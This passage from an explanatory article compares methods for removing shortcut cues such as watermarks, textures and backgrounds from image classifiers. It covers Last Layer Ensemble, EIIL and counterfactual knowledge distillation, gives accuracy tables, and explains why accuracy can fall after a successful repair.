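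Methods that infer the cue labels had the same trouble. One of them, EIIL, infers the labels from a briefly trained network, and the shortcut it reduced depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the extra object 60.6% of the time. EIIL then reduced the accuracy drop from a wrong background to 4.2 points but raised the drop from a wrong object to 24.7. After two passes, both agreement rates were about 71%, and the accuracy drops were 21.5 points for a wrong background and 6.8 for a wrong object.

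### Several shortcuts in ImageNet

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to weaken one shortcut at a time. They added watermarks, changed textures with style transfer (which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture), or swapped backgrounds. They tested the model's reliance on watermarks with ImageNet-W, on textures with a set of restyled ImageNet pictures, and on backgrounds with the two pasted versions of ImageNet-9.

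| Alteration in training | Clean accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Changed texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | −25.4 points | +30 points | −69.4 points | −5.2 points |
| Watermark | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

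Adding watermarks during training greatly reduced the damage from watermarks. Li and colleagues also conclude that each alteration strengthened some other shortcut, but this is much less certain here than on UrbanCars. The rise in the carton gain from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test pictures, so the changes from 5.2 to 5.3 and 5.7 points amount to roughly 6 and 19. One of these effects has a plausible mechanism, since style transfer can make a watermark stand out more.

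Last Layer Ensemble, in the bottom row, is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate last layer for each alteration and one for unaltered pictures, all on the same encoder. Another small classifier learns to recognise which alteration a picture has had. For a new picture x, the method weights each layer's logits by that classifier's answer:

logits(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) × logits_d(x)

Here d is an alteration. If the classifier is 90% sure that a picture has a watermark, the layer trained on watermarked pictures gets 90% of the weight. The layers can then specialise, so no single layer has to handle alterations that conflict.

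When Li and colleagues left out the classifier and averaged the layers equally, the overall fall with a watermark grew from 6.2 to 17.8 points and the carton gain from 10 to 36. A single last layer trained on all the alterations together did nearly as well as the full method on the overall watermark test, with a fall of 6.7 points, but did worse on cartons, restyled pictures and backgrounds.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with a wrong background, 2.7 with a wrong object and 5.9 with both. The ensemble also helped a vision transformer pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It reduced the drop in overall accuracy with a watermark from 4.6 to 2.5 points and the gain for the carton class from 24 to 6 points, while clean accuracy stayed at 83.7%.

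The method doesn't need a label on every picture, but its users have to know how many shortcuts there are and what kind each one is, and have a program that can alter each cue, so it would not have helped with the diving cages around white sharks before anyone had noticed them. Some of the tests also closely resemble the alterations used in training. Compared with ordinary last-layer training, the ensemble reduced the loss by 8.4 points on the restyled pictures, which style transfer had produced, but by only 1.3 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of real artworks and other renditions.

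### Generating counterexamples

Bender and colleagues avoid having to name the cue in advance. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works in a loop:

1. An image generator changes a training picture until the model gives a different answer.
2. A teacher, human or automatic, judges whether the object itself has changed.
3. If only something irrelevant has changed, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.
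4. The model trains again, and the loop repeats.

In one test, the model had to recognise smiles in portraits with a copyright tag in the bottom right corner, and the researchers had correlated the tag's opacity with the label. Before the repair, the generator could change the model's answer by altering the tag, but afterwards it had to change the facial expression.

The researchers measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to each combination of class and cue. If a tag matched the label in 95% of pictures, a model that used only the tag would have a standard accuracy of 95% but an average group accuracy of 50%. RR-ClArC, shown in the table, is a later method related to Class Artifact Compensation that penalises sensitivity to the artefact during training.

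| Task and misleading cue | Original | DFR | Projection | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile; copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle; size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

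Counterexamples gave the best result on four of the five tasks, even though the other repair methods had perfect labels for the cues. Counterexamples also work when the cue matches the label in every training picture. DFR cannot be used in that case because there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

In most of these experiments, however, the teacher was unusually good. It was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and anyone who had such data could have trained their model on it directly. The researchers tried a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation. The human improved the model, while a teacher that answered at random ruined it. The choice of image generator also mattered. With an older one, accuracy on the tissue pictures fell from 55.3% to 48.4%.

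None of the five datasets is ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are far more pairs of labels that a picture could be changed between, and a teacher would have to be able to tell similar breeds of terrier apart.

### Why accuracy may fall after a successful repair

A repair can remove evidence that predicts the label in the validation set, as the watermark did for the invented buckets. Anders and colleagues therefore expect measured accuracy to fall when a repair succeeds, and warn that this drop is hard to distinguish from one caused by merely confusing the network.

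How far accuracy falls depends on how often the validation pictures contain the artefact. For the coloured digits, the cue had added only about 0.02 percentage points. None of ImageNet's 50 validation cartons has the Chinese watermark, so ignoring it should not lower accuracy on that class. By contrast, a model that stopped recognising the one building in Buenos Aires could lose much of its score on the planetarium class.

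Choosing a model by ordinary accuracy can therefore mean choosing the wrong one. On UrbanCars, Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, had the highest accuracy with the cues in their training proportions, at 98.3%. With both cues wrong, its accuracy was only 36.5%. Last Layer Ensemble scored 96.7% in the first case and 90.8% in the second.

To test whether a repair has worked, accuracy should be reported for each combination of class and cue. An average can hide poor accuracy in one group, and the lowest figure alone doesn't show which cue is responsible, so Li and colleagues report the loss of accuracy for each cue separately. For ImageNet, this means testing the model on pictures of the affected class with and without the mark, and on pictures of other objects with the mark, then counting how many wrong answers name the affected class. The test should use different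 marks from those used for the repair, and the model should be checked for other shortcuts before and after the repair.

Researchers cannot form such groups without labels for the cue, so in that case Bender and colleagues use a measure they call feedback accuracy. They generate counterfactuals from validation images and calculate the share in which the relevant feature has changed, according to the teacher. This share rises as the model stops responding to irrelevant changes, but it is only as reliable as the teacher's judgement and the generator's ability to find the model's weaknesses.
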